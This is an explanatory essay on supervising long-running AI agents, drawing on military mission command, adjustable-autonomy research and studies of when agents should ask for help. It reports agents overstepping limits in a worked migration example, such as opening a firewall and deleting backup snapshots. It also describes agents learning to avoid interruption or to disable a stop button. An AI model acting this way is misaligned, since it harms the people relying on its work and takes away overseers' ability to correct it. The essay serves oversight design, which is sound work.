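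New steps also need success rates. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with benchmark results and updating them as the agent works. The system keeps a count of successes and failures for each kind of step, and estimates the success rate as successes divided by the total. If it starts with nine successes and one failure, the estimate is 90%. After one more success and two more failures, the estimate falls to 10 out of 13, or 77%.

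The result depends on how much weight the benchmark gets. If the system had started with 90 successes and 10 failures, the same three results would have lowered the estimate only to 88%. More weight on the benchmark keeps a few unlucky results from lowering the estimate too much, but it also makes the estimate fall slowly when the new method doesn't work.

The system can also learn only from steps whose results somebody has verified. If the schedule leaves the agent alone for 100 steps, the system gets no reliable information about those steps until the next check. It may therefore keep using an optimistic estimate and a long interval just when the agent is starting to struggle. Automated tests could provide evidence sooner, but only about the mistakes they cover.

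Zhou and colleagues showed in simulations that their method can handle different success rates and times for each step. When a task had a cluster of unreliable steps in the middle, the method placed more checks there. But their experiment with people used fixed estimates for each type of task and runs prepared in advance, so it didn't test whether recalculating the schedule helps when an agent changes its plan.

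Even quickly recalculating the schedule can come too late to prevent harm. Ma and colleagues found that agents dropped protective steps while replanning after a failure. An agent could switch to a new method and run its most dangerous command before the system finishes the new schedule. To prevent this, the system would have to examine the new plan before allowing the agent's next action.

Another approach is to schedule only the next review. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a language model reviews an agent's work and decides whether the agent should continue or go back to an earlier state. It also rates how urgent the next review is, from 0 to 1, which determines how long the agent may work until then. An agent that seems to be struggling gets a shorter interval, and it can also ask for a review early.

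This method works without a list of all the remaining steps or a success rate for each one, but it needs a reviewer that can recognise trouble. A model acting as reviewer may miss the same problems the agent does. The scheduled reviews also cover work the agent has already done, so the agent could still delete the snapshots before the next review.

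## What does mission command use in place of step-by-step approval?

An overseer needs a list of the remaining steps to recalculate a checkpoint schedule, and an agent whose plan has just failed may not have one. Army commanders face the same difficulty, since they may be out of reach when the enemy does something unexpected and so unable to approve each step of the response. Many Western armies therefore use mission command, in which a commander states what a unit must achieve and why, and the officer on the spot decides how.

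### Orders that go out of date

Prussia began to reform its army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan was certain to hold beyond the first encounter with the main enemy force. He wanted commanders to issue only essential orders and leave the tactical details to subordinates, who could see what was happening. The German army wrote these ideas into its regulations in 1888, and they became known as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

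The US Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on mission command, reprints a similar rule from American field regulations of 1905. If an order will take a long time to arrive, or its author can't fully predict the conditions its recipient will face, it should stress the goal and "leave open the means to be employed". An engineer who writes instructions on Friday for an agent to follow on Sunday night is in much the same position. Commander's intent, the statement of purpose central to modern doctrine, entered the US Army's main operations manual in 1982, and British doctrine has advocated mission command since the 1990s.

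Historians disagree about how consistently German officers worked this way. At Königgrätz in 1866, Prince Frederick Charles attacked the Austrians on his own initiative and nearly lost the battle before a second Prussian army arrived. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found that junior commanders did not usually act independently. Better communications and a habit of leading from the front let senior officers supervise them closely. A German training document from 1944 put departures from orders at about 5%.

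Armies still don't practice mission command as their doctrine describes it. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training command, said in *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". Armies have therefore tested mission command less thoroughly than its reputation suggests, and commanders who can reach their subordinates often take back control.

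### A purpose and its limits

Commander's intent is a statement of a mission's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. It may also list a few key tasks for the force as a whole. The U.S. Army advises keeping it to a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can easily remember. Field Marshal William Slim, a British commander in the Second World War, let his staff write his operation orders but always wrote the paragraph on intention himself.

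For the weekend migration, the engineer might write: "Move the customer database while customers keep ordering. Lose no customer data and expose none. Until I approve the switch, we must be able to go back to the old database." When the copying tool fails, the agent can compare new methods against these instructions. They give it a reason not to open the firewall, delete the snapshots or send new orders only to the new host, although the engineer foresaw none of these. As with any broad rule, the agent still has to recognise when an action would break it, for example that deleting a particular folder would make it impossible to go back to the old database.

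American officers should also understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. The same practice would help when one agent manages others. If the managing agent tells another only to free some disk space, the second agent can't know that the snapshots matter to the migration.

In practice, officers often leave out the wider purpose. Stewart (2009) reports in *Mission Command* that the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues examined 35 intent statements from US field exercises. Only eight explained the higher-level goals, while details of the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein suspected that the exercises were partly to blame, because they didn't simulate any higher-level activity. Only five statements named an outcome to avoid. That omission would be worse for AI agents, since the summaries they rely on in long runs tend to drop instructions about what to leave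 alone.

Orders also limit a subordinate's freedom by setting boundaries, timings and coordination with other units, and commanders keep some decisions for themselves. If the plan fails, the subordinate can change the method but must stay within these limits. The limits are tighter in some phases of an operation than in others. In an air assault, the flight and landing need precise coordination, but the troops can move more freely once they are on the ground. Similarly, the engineer could let the agent choose how to copy the data but require a fixed sequence for switching traffic.

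Setting too few limits can cause serious failures. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan gave his brigades little more than a target, a route and a deadline. At one point, one brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of strong control.

### How commanders keep track of the plan

Before an operation starts, subordinates explain their plan to the commander in what soldiers call a back-brief. In April 1864, General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see the plan as early as possible. In a reply dated six days later, Sherman promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against the other Union armies. The promise showed Grant that Sherman understood both his own part and the whole campaign.

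An agent that presents a plan for approval does something similar to a back-brief, but the engineer can approve a sensible plan without learning whether the agent understands its purpose. A back-brief would also cover why each step matters. This helps if the plan fails, because a subordinate who understands the purpose is more likely to choose a suitable alternative. The engineer could also ask for a new back-brief whenever the agent makes a major change.

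Commanders also list in advance the facts they must hear about at once, which US doctrine calls commander's critical information requirements. When the plan fails, subordinates can use the list to decide which news is important enough to wake the commander. The engineer's list might include the loss of any backup, any new outside access to customer data, and any orders stored only on the new host. The agent could report these without stopping work, but only if it noticed them. In many reported accidents, agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so software independent of the agent would have to detect some of these events.

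A decision point is a moment when the commander expects to make a particular choice, usually because a certain condition is met. It is meant to give the commander options as the situation develops, according to From the Green Notebook's *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022). In The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a summary of US doctrine, staff prepare these options during planning by identifying likely departures from the plan and possible responses to each. During the operation, they compare the situation with the order.

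The engineer could set a decision point for six o'clock on Sunday evening. If the copy is still incomplete then, the engineer chooses between postponing the switch and closing the shop for an hour. A plan-step checkpoint before the switch would not trigger at that time, because the agent would still be copying. The decision point works even if the agent has changed every step leading up to it. But it offers no prepared options for an event nobody considered.

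Commanders change a plan during an operation by issuing a fragmentary order, which contains only the changes and leaves the rest of the original order in force. Subordinates get the new plan quickly and don't have to reread the old one. The engineer might write, "Copy the orders table in pieces. Switch traffic at 3 a.m. on Monday. Everything else stands." But "everything else" could include an approval that depended on switching early on Sunday. A safe amendment would also cancel any approvals that the change has made invalid.

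### Proceeding unless the commander objects

Under command by negation, a subordinate reports an intended action and carries it out unless the superior refuses. The US Navy developed this practice in the 1980s, when radar aircraft, underwater sensors and satellites gave fleet commanders more information than they could handle. An officer marks the report "UNODIR", for "unless otherwise directed", and keeps the superior informed. The US Army also expects subordinates, as far as possible, to report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander specifically denies permission.

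If the plan fails, the subordinate can keep working while the commander still has a chance to stop the work. At two on Saturday morning, the agent could message the engineer: "The copying tool has failed on the orders table. I will copy the table in pieces, starting in ten minutes unless you object." If the engineer slept through the message, the migration would still go ahead without delay.

The engineer could also sleep through a message about deleting the snapshots, and the agent can't tell whether silence means that the engineer agrees, is asleep or hasn't received the message. Approval by silence takes even less thought than pressing a button, which people often do out of habit. Command by negation therefore suits actions that the engineer can still undo after reading the message late. If the engineer may take eight hours to answer, an action that becomes permanent after one hour needs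 explicit approval.

The practice has drawbacks at sea too. A constant flow of reports can tempt senior officers to interfere in details, which defeats the practice's purpose. A subordinate may also take an action that makes sense locally but escalates the wider conflict.

### Do subordinates decide as their commander intended?

Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer and professor at the US Military Academy, tested this in four active-duty US battalions. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.

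Shattuck then gave everyone two reports of a changed situation. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, they had finished early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders described the responses they expected, then compared them with the company commanders' decisions.

The battalion commanders judged that the decisions matched their intent in 17 of 32 cases (53%). Shattuck rejected six of these matches, which left 11 (34%). In three of the six, the company commander had reached the expected decision only by misreading the situation. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

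The company commanders had all briefed their plans back, so a good back-brief evidently doesn't guarantee a good decision after the plan changes. Time served with a particular commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, didn't seem to help either. The company commanders whose decisions matched had referred to the statement of intent and considered the need to coordinate with neighbouring units. The others generally hadn't referred to the intent, and some stuck to their assigned mission even when a major event elsewhere threatened the battalion's larger goal.

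Stewart points out that the experiment appears to have tested whether subordinates chose the same solution as their commander, although other solutions might also have satisfied the intent. If the three "right lines" decisions count as successes and the three lucky ones don't, at least 14 of the 32 decisions were acceptable. If all 15 rejected decisions also fell within the intent, the total would be 29. We can't tell from the experiment where in this range the true figure lies, and any estimate based on only 16 company commanders would be rough.

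Stewart links this choice of standard to a difference in military culture. Researchers associate the British army with problem bounding, in which the commander's intent sets a range of acceptable solutions, and the US Army with problem solving, in which it guides subordinates towards a particular one. A survey of 30 officers from each army fits this pattern. More than 80% of the British officers ranked the higher commander's intent above their assigned task and its purpose, compared with 40% of the Americans. Stewart considers the evidence for the distinction inconclusive and doesn't regard either approach as better.

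Later tests asked people to recognise what a commander wanted, which is easier than choosing an action. In a multinational exercise in 2004, more than a hundred headquarters staff judged whether statements were consistent with their commander's intent. In one analysis, they were right 70% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Participants in non-English-speaking countries did worse but were just as confident. The teams that worked most closely with the commander did best, mainly because they were better at recognising what the commander did not want. In a US–Singapore experiment, teams with more sophisticated command software did worse on a similar test than teams with basic tools.

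An engineer could adapt Shattuck's method by giving an agent the intent and asking what it would do if the disk filled up or the copy finished early. The test is whether the agent stays within the intent, so the engineer should accept any safe solution, even an unexpected one. Because the answers only show what the agent says it would do, the engineer should also cause these events in a practice migration and watch how it responds.

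### What can an agent supply?

Several writers have applied ideas from military command to AI agents. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026), a US Air Force cyber officer argues that the military should treat agents as subordinates and give them a mission and a statement of intent. *First contact* (rob137, 2026) compares the first year of AI coding tools to commanding a section, a small group of soldiers under direct supervision. It proposes the platoon commander, who works through the leaders of several sections, as a better model for what comes next.

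There is little direct evidence that agents can follow intent. Nichols bases the argument partly on a hobby project in which dozens of agents at home look for underpriced computer hardware, and admits that "nobody audits me but me". Whether the comparison holds depends on which of the doctrine's requirements for soldiers agents can meet.

Agents can be very competent, but unevenly so. Nichols cites METR's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Someone who has seen an officer do difficult work can usually assume that they can do simpler work of the same kind. An engineer can't safely assume this about an agent, and would need to test the agent on the particular tasks in the migration.

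Shared understanding is harder to achieve. Soldiers acquire it through years of common training, yet some officers in Shattuck's study still disagreed about what "delay" meant. An agent knows a lot about databases in general, and the engineer can write down the company's rules, but the agent may lose them during a long run. People may also give the agent wrong information about its situation. Nichols points to three Anthropic evaluations that caused real-world incidents because models had internet access that their instructions said they lacked.

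Benjamin Jensen, a professor of strategic studies, described mission command as "a management of trust" in C4ISRNET's *One key to artificial intelligence on the battlefield* (2019). The trust has to be mutual. Commanders give more freedom to subordinates who have proved themselves, and subordinates take more initiative when they expect their commander to support them after an honest mistake. An engineer can learn to trust an agent from its record, but promising the agent support probably adds little because it has no career to protect.

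An agent's record also differs from a soldier's. A test of one copy of a model provides evidence about every other copy, which is an advantage. But Nichols warns that copies can fail together because they share the same flaws. If the company replaces the model, the old record may no longer apply.

An agent can't take personal responsibility for its work. In the U.S. Army, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do, and subordinates answer to them for how they use that authority. An overseer can withdraw an agent that fails, but the agent has no career to lose. Nichols concludes that the agent's share of the responsibility therefore falls on the commander. The engineer would then have more responsibility than a manager of human staff, and might know less about what happened overnight.

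Mission command also lets subordinates decide when to disobey an order, a freedom that an overseer may not want to give an agent. In a story Stewart retells, a Prussian major defended a mistake by saying he had followed orders, and Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he would know when *not* to obey. An agent with this freedom could decide that its checkpoints no longer applied. But an engineer, unlike Moltke, can use the harness to block a forbidden action however the agent interprets the intent. The overseer can then give the agent wide freedom to choose its methods without letting it change its limits.

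Some critics doubt that agents are ready for even this much freedom. In *The Revenge of Command-and-Control*, the management writer Jurgen Appelo, who has long encouraged managers to delegate, describes organisations going back to telling agents what to do. Appelo jokes that an agent might not distinguish "between a sinking ship and a cheese sandwich". This is an opinion, not a test result, but the PocketOS deletion shows why a manager might share it. Nichols also wants strong safeguards. Each trial unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and a technical certifying officer, and would record every human intervention. Nichols would not yet let such units use lethal force.

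Another criticism is that AI could weaken mission command among people. Air University's *Mission Command*, an annotated bibliography, includes a warning that senior commanders with the same information as their forward units may start making decisions for those units. Sigg found the same pattern in the German army as communications improved. An engineer with a live feed of every command an agent runs might likewise go back to approving each step.

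Developments Today's *The debate is shifting from approval points to design architecture* describes a proposal to build a commander's preferences and intent into military software from the start. Supporters of the proposal argue that final approval can come too late, because the software may already have narrowed the options. The engineer who had to approve the traffic switch to avoid losing 12,800 orders had this problem. But preferences set in advance can also go out of date, so people would need a way to revise them during the operation.

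Mission command also has a default for cases of doubt, which overseers shouldn't copy unchanged. If subordinates are unsure whether to contact their commander or seize a brief opportunity, the U.S. Army tells them to act, provided they stay within the commander's intent. In its 1941 field manual, the Army warned that it would criticize inaction more harshly than an error of judgement. This makes sense in battle, where the enemy can use any delay. Early in the weekend migration, waiting would only delay the work by a few hours, but the company could lose its data if the agent deletes the snapshots. An agent in doubt about an irreversible action should therefore stop and ask. Once the agent has started to switch traffic, stopping may be more dangerous than finishing, and the engineer would have to decide beforehand what the agent should do if nobody answers.

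## What did adjustable autonomy research find about handing decisions back to people?

Mission command doesn't specify what an agent should do if it asks for a decision and nobody answers. Researchers who built robots and software assistants worked on this problem around 2000, in a field called adjustable autonomy. An agent has adjustable autonomy if its authority to decide can change during a task. Passing authority over a decision from the agent to a person, or back, is called a transfer of control.

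### One level for a whole task

Engineers first described shared control with fixed scales. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer acts and ignores the person. At one middle level the computer waits for approval, and at the next it acts unless the person objects within a set time, much like command by negation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system could collect data by itself but leave the choice of action to a person.

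*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar scale for today's agents, with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission for something consequential. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, uses these five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

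A single autonomy level doesn't suit a long run well, though it is a reasonable label for a product. In the weekend migration, the engineer could be an observer while the agent copies tables, because a mistake there would only waste time. Giving the agent the same freedom would be reckless when it runs out of disk space and considers deleting the snapshots. A single level also doesn't specify what the agent should do when the approver is asleep.

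### When to act, ask or do nothing

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a calculation that an assistant could repeat for every decision. The example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had opened and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability *p* that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then act, ask or do nothing, whichever had the highest expected value:

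`expected value = p × (value if the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value if not)`

Suppose the values are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Choice | User wants help | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Doing nothing is best if *p* is below 24%, asking is best between 24% and 82%, and acting is best above 82%. These thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the assistant should be more certain before it interrupts.

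The same calculation shows why the migration agent needs different amounts of freedom at different times. If a wrong deletion is worth −20 instead of 0, the agent should ask before deleting unless it is at least 99.3% sure.

Horvitz also planned for users who didn't answer. LookOut's animated character waited for a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when the user was more likely to want the service. Stopping was harmless because the user could still schedule the meeting by hand, but an agent halfway through a migration can't stop as safely.

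### The Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied what happens when an agent hands a decision to its user while other people are waiting for the answer. Their evidence came from Electric Elves, a team of software agents that their own research group used at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch and track the user's location. It contacted the user through a dialog box on a workstation, a handheld organiser or a mobile phone.

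Friday's hardest regular decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday but might not see Friday's question, and everyone else at the meeting depended on the answer.

The first version learned from examples of what users had chosen, including when they wanted Friday to ask. Once it had learned to ask about a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room wasting their time. The team then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. This helped at first, but when the agents ran around the clock they made some memorable mistakes:

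- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
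- Tambe's Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation after a time-out, although Tambe didn't want to give it.

Waiting indefinitely for a person's answer kept the decision with that person but held up the team. A time limit kept the team on schedule but left the decision to the agent, which often made it badly. Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent shouldn't have to commit to either approach. They also wanted it to look several steps ahead, since one long delay would have annoyed people less than fifty short ones.

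### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

Their alternative was a transfer-of-control strategy, a conditional sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. Some steps give control to a person or to the agent, usually for a limited time. Others change the arrangements with the rest of the team, typically by postponing a deadline to allow more time for the decision. Friday might ask the user, wait ten minutes, delay the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and then decide alone.

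To compare strategies, the researchers calculated each one's expected utility. For the strategy "ask, then decide alone at time *T*", it is:

`EU = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_person − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_agent − W(T)]`

Q is the expected quality of a decision, based on the chance of a mistake and how much harm it would do. p(*t*) describes how likely the person is to reply at each moment, and W(*t*) is the loss from having waited until then. The first part of the formula covers replies that arrive in time. The second covers the case where no reply arrives, so the agent bears the loss from the whole wait and still has to decide for itself.

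Suppose the copying tool fails on the orders table, and the migration agent has two safe ways to continue. The engineer knows who uses the table, so the engineer's choice is worth 100 points and the agent's is worth 60. Waiting subtracts 5 times the square of the hours waited, which is 5 points after one hour, 20 after two and 45 after three. The engineer replies after two hours on average and is equally likely to reply at any moment.

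If the agent waits two hours before deciding alone, the calculation has two parts:

- There is a 63.2% chance of a reply within two hours. The average waiting cost in those cases is 5.1 points, so they contribute 0.632 × 94.9 = 60.0.
- There is a 36.8% chance of silence, which contributes 0.368 × (60 − 20) = 14.7.

The total is 74.7 points, compared with 60 for deciding at once and also 60 for waiting indefinitely. Two hours is the best limit in this case, but the limit depends on how quickly the engineer usually replies:

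| Average reply time | Decide at once | Wait indefinitely | Ask with the best time limit | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 8 hours |
| 2 hours | 60 | 60 | 74.7 | 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 | −60 | 64.6 | 1 hour |

In this example, the agent should give a slow person less time than a fast one, because each extra hour of waiting is less likely to bring an answer.

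The agent could also postpone the traffic switch. Suppose that doing so after two hours without a reply carries a 5-point penalty and resets the waiting penalty to its starting level. Asking for another two hours then raises the total from 74.7 to 78.3. If the penalty for postponing were more than 14.7 points, the agent would do better to decide alone. That penalty may also grow each time, as it did for people whose meeting was repeatedly rescheduled. Postponing the switch could also make an earlier approval out of date.

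Scerri and colleagues proved that no single strategy is best in every situation. If the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because nothing about its situation has changed. It makes sense for the agent to take the decision back when the harm is accelerating. Extending the time available for a decision helps most when the person is moderately likely to reply, because someone who hardly ever answers won't use the extra time and someone who answers quickly doesn't need it.

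Their estimates for Electric Elves show how much depends on the situation:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide alone | Ask, delay, then decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user active in it and in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user active in it but away | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user passive and away | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

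The enormous negative numbers come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking of the strategies is informative. In the last row, asking the user is no better than deciding immediately, because the user is unlikely to answer in time.

### How Friday chose a strategy

A user who leaves the office becomes harder to reach, so the best strategy can change partway through. The researchers handled this with a Markov decision process, which models a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. It lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the reward or penalty for reaching it.

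For a meeting, the state included who controlled the decision, whether the user had replied, the time left, the user's location and any earlier delays. Friday could ask, wait, delay or cancel the meeting, or announce whether the user would attend. A program calculated the value of every state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that could follow. This produced a table of the best action in each of 2,800 states. Friday looked up its current state, took the listed action, and checked the table again when something changed.

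This fixed the earlier failures by attaching penalties to them. Cancelling a meeting by mistake carried a large penalty, so Friday asked the user before cancelling. Each delay also carried a penalty, which was infinite for the fourth.

Users could also overrule the calculation with constraints. Some users forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask them in certain situations. If every action in a state was forbidden, the program ruled out that state, along with any earlier action that might lead to it. Adding ten constraints collected from all the users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states in one version of the model.

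An engineer could use such a constraint to guard against the problem of the 12,800 orders. If the constraint forbids any state where new orders exist only on the new host before approval, the program would also rule out steps that risk leading to that state. But someone has to include that state in the model beforehand, and a database migration has far more possible states than a meeting.

### Seven months in an office

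Ten people used the system between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of their meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The agents also ran seven auctions to choose speakers for research meetings and settled five of them without the human team leader.

According to Scerri and colleagues, the new version never repeated the old one's catastrophic mistakes. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. The group largely stopped sending emails about late arrivals. Some people also started coming to meetings early, in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

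This is better evidence than most research on handing over control provides, because real people relied on the agents every day. However, one research group tested its own system without a comparison group, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't establish whether the decisions were optimal. A 2008 retrospective by Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why*, drew lessons about privacy and social norms as well as autonomy.

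Longer strategies were also useful outside the office setting. In simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases. Handing the decision to the most capable person and leaving it there was usually best when waiting did little harm. If the harm from waiting grew quickly, the agent gave that person a brief chance to decide and then took the decision back.

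Small errors in the penalties made little difference near the settings Friday used. Elsewhere, a slight change could produce very different behaviour, particularly a change in the value of a meeting held without the user. An engineer who had to guess the penalty for an hour's delay would want to test several guesses before trusting the result.

### Unanswered requests today

Current guidance for developers often covers only the first step of a strategy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent consult a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. On a long task, the agent can pause, send an email and resume when somebody approves. This is the same one-step handover that left the first Electric Elves users sitting in meeting rooms. It is safe for deleting the old database, which can wait for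 days, but a poor plan for a problem in the middle of the traffic switch.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the exact command that needs approval and lets the agent work on something else until the answer comes. The saved command can't change in the meantime, but the approval can still become out of date.

*AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents in which a question that goes unanswered for too long passes to the asking agent's superior. The superior receives the original objective, the question and the available evidence, and can clarify the task or give it to another agent. The system never treats silence as acceptance of a missing result. A company could do the same with people. The agent might ask the engineer, try a colleague after an hour, and then go back to serving all customers from the old database. When an action is irreversible, a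 last step like this is safer than letting the agent decide alone, as Friday usually did.

A person's answer may also be worth less than it is in the model. The Electric Elves calculation treated every reply as correct, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If the engineer in the worked example is tired and their choice is worth 65 points instead of 100, the best time limit falls from two hours to 15 minutes, and asking gains only 0.3 points over letting the agent choose.

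### Several agents and one person

Scerri and colleagues considered one decision at a time but noted that giving a person many decisions at once would slow down every reply. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study that problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*. In their model, several agents each lack one piece of information and share access to one person, who is only sometimes available. An agent can search for the information, ask for it, or do work that doesn't depend on it. After asking, it can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

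An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can keep working while it waits. In one example from this research, giving the agent one extra unit of work changes its best first move from searching to asking. The chance that the person ends up answering rises from 50% to 75%, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent manages alone. The migration agent should ask about the orders table as soon as the tool fails, then copy other tables. That work must not depend on the answer, or each hour of it will add to what is wasted if the person refuses.

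A person should sometimes answer a less urgent question first. Suppose task A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in old records, while task B is less urgent but its agent probably won't. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for the third task.

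The researchers' method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cut the average cost by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a small study with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks. Like the earlier work, it assumes somebody knows the costs, the person's availability and the chance that a search will succeed. It also assumes every answer is correct.

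### Does the agent notice that it should ask?

Friday's developers chose in advance four kinds of decision that might need a person: whether the user would attend a meeting, whether to close an auction, whether the user would take on a role, and what to order for lunch. An agent on a long run has to recognise such decisions itself, and tests of language models suggest that a transfer-of-control strategy would fail most often at this step.

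*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a broken tool or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and correctly held back in 59.1% of those they shouldn't.

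The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only asked for a report. Seven of them cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output. More capable models won't necessarily fix this. From one generation to the next, Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at doing tasks but worse at declining them.

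An agent that does notice a doubtful decision still has to judge whether to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this with predictions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. In the simplest case, an agent should ask when its chance of being right is below this threshold:

`threshold = 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)`

If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, the threshold for acting without asking is 75%. The researchers told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, without saying how bad an error would be compared with asking, and looked for the accuracy at which each model asked for help half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same company. For two others it was above 100%, so they would tend to ask even when the prediction was certain to be right. An engineer who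 replaced one model with another could get a very different number of requests for help from the same instructions.

Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 64.7% of the time, which rose to 87.1% when it was told the penalties and given more time to reason. Training a small Qwen model to work through the calculation raised its score to essentially 100%, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy. Without that figure, which nobody can supply on a real migration, the model made up its own and scored about 84%.

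*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an agent needs and lets the agent discover the gaps as it works. Agents tended to fill the gaps with confident assumptions. Training a model with rewards for asking about real gaps and avoiding needless questions made it better at seeking help.

Other researchers propose adding a separate estimate of how the work is going. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a small model hand its task to a larger one partway through, based on a continually updated probability that the small model will succeed. The system learns from labelled past runs how to turn signs of uncertainty into that probability. In *LEASH* (2026), statistical scores trigger the handover without a request from the agent. In one example, an agent standardising the fonts in a presentation kept clicking on a menu that didn't respond. At step 11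 the system handed the task to a stronger model, which wrote a script and finished the job.

Both systems hand over to another model, which, unlike a person, won't be asleep when the request arrives. They also detect when an agent is struggling, but the migration agent may do its worst damage when it isn't struggling. Opening the firewall to the whole internet got the copy running again, so an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing would have gone up.

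## Can a power to interrupt at any time replace planned checkpoints?

An agent that doesn't notice its own mistakes won't ask for help, but a person watching it can still step in. Interrupting an agent doesn't require a list of steps, success rates or a forecast of where the danger will arise. An engineer who saw the migration agent open the firewall could press stop, even though nobody had planned for a firewall problem.

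A power to interrupt at any time can replace planned checkpoints only if the agent stops when told to, the overseer notices the problem early enough, and the stop doesn't cause damage of its own. Most of the theory on interruption covers only whether the agent has a reason to avoid being stopped.

### How an agent can learn to avoid interruptions

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so outdoor trips earn only about 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the outdoor boxes more. Because an interruption can reduce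 reward, an agent that expects a reward for finishing a task could also learn to disable its stop button.

Interruptibility is the property that an overseer can stop or redirect an agent at any time, and the agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek this. To define it precisely, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour:

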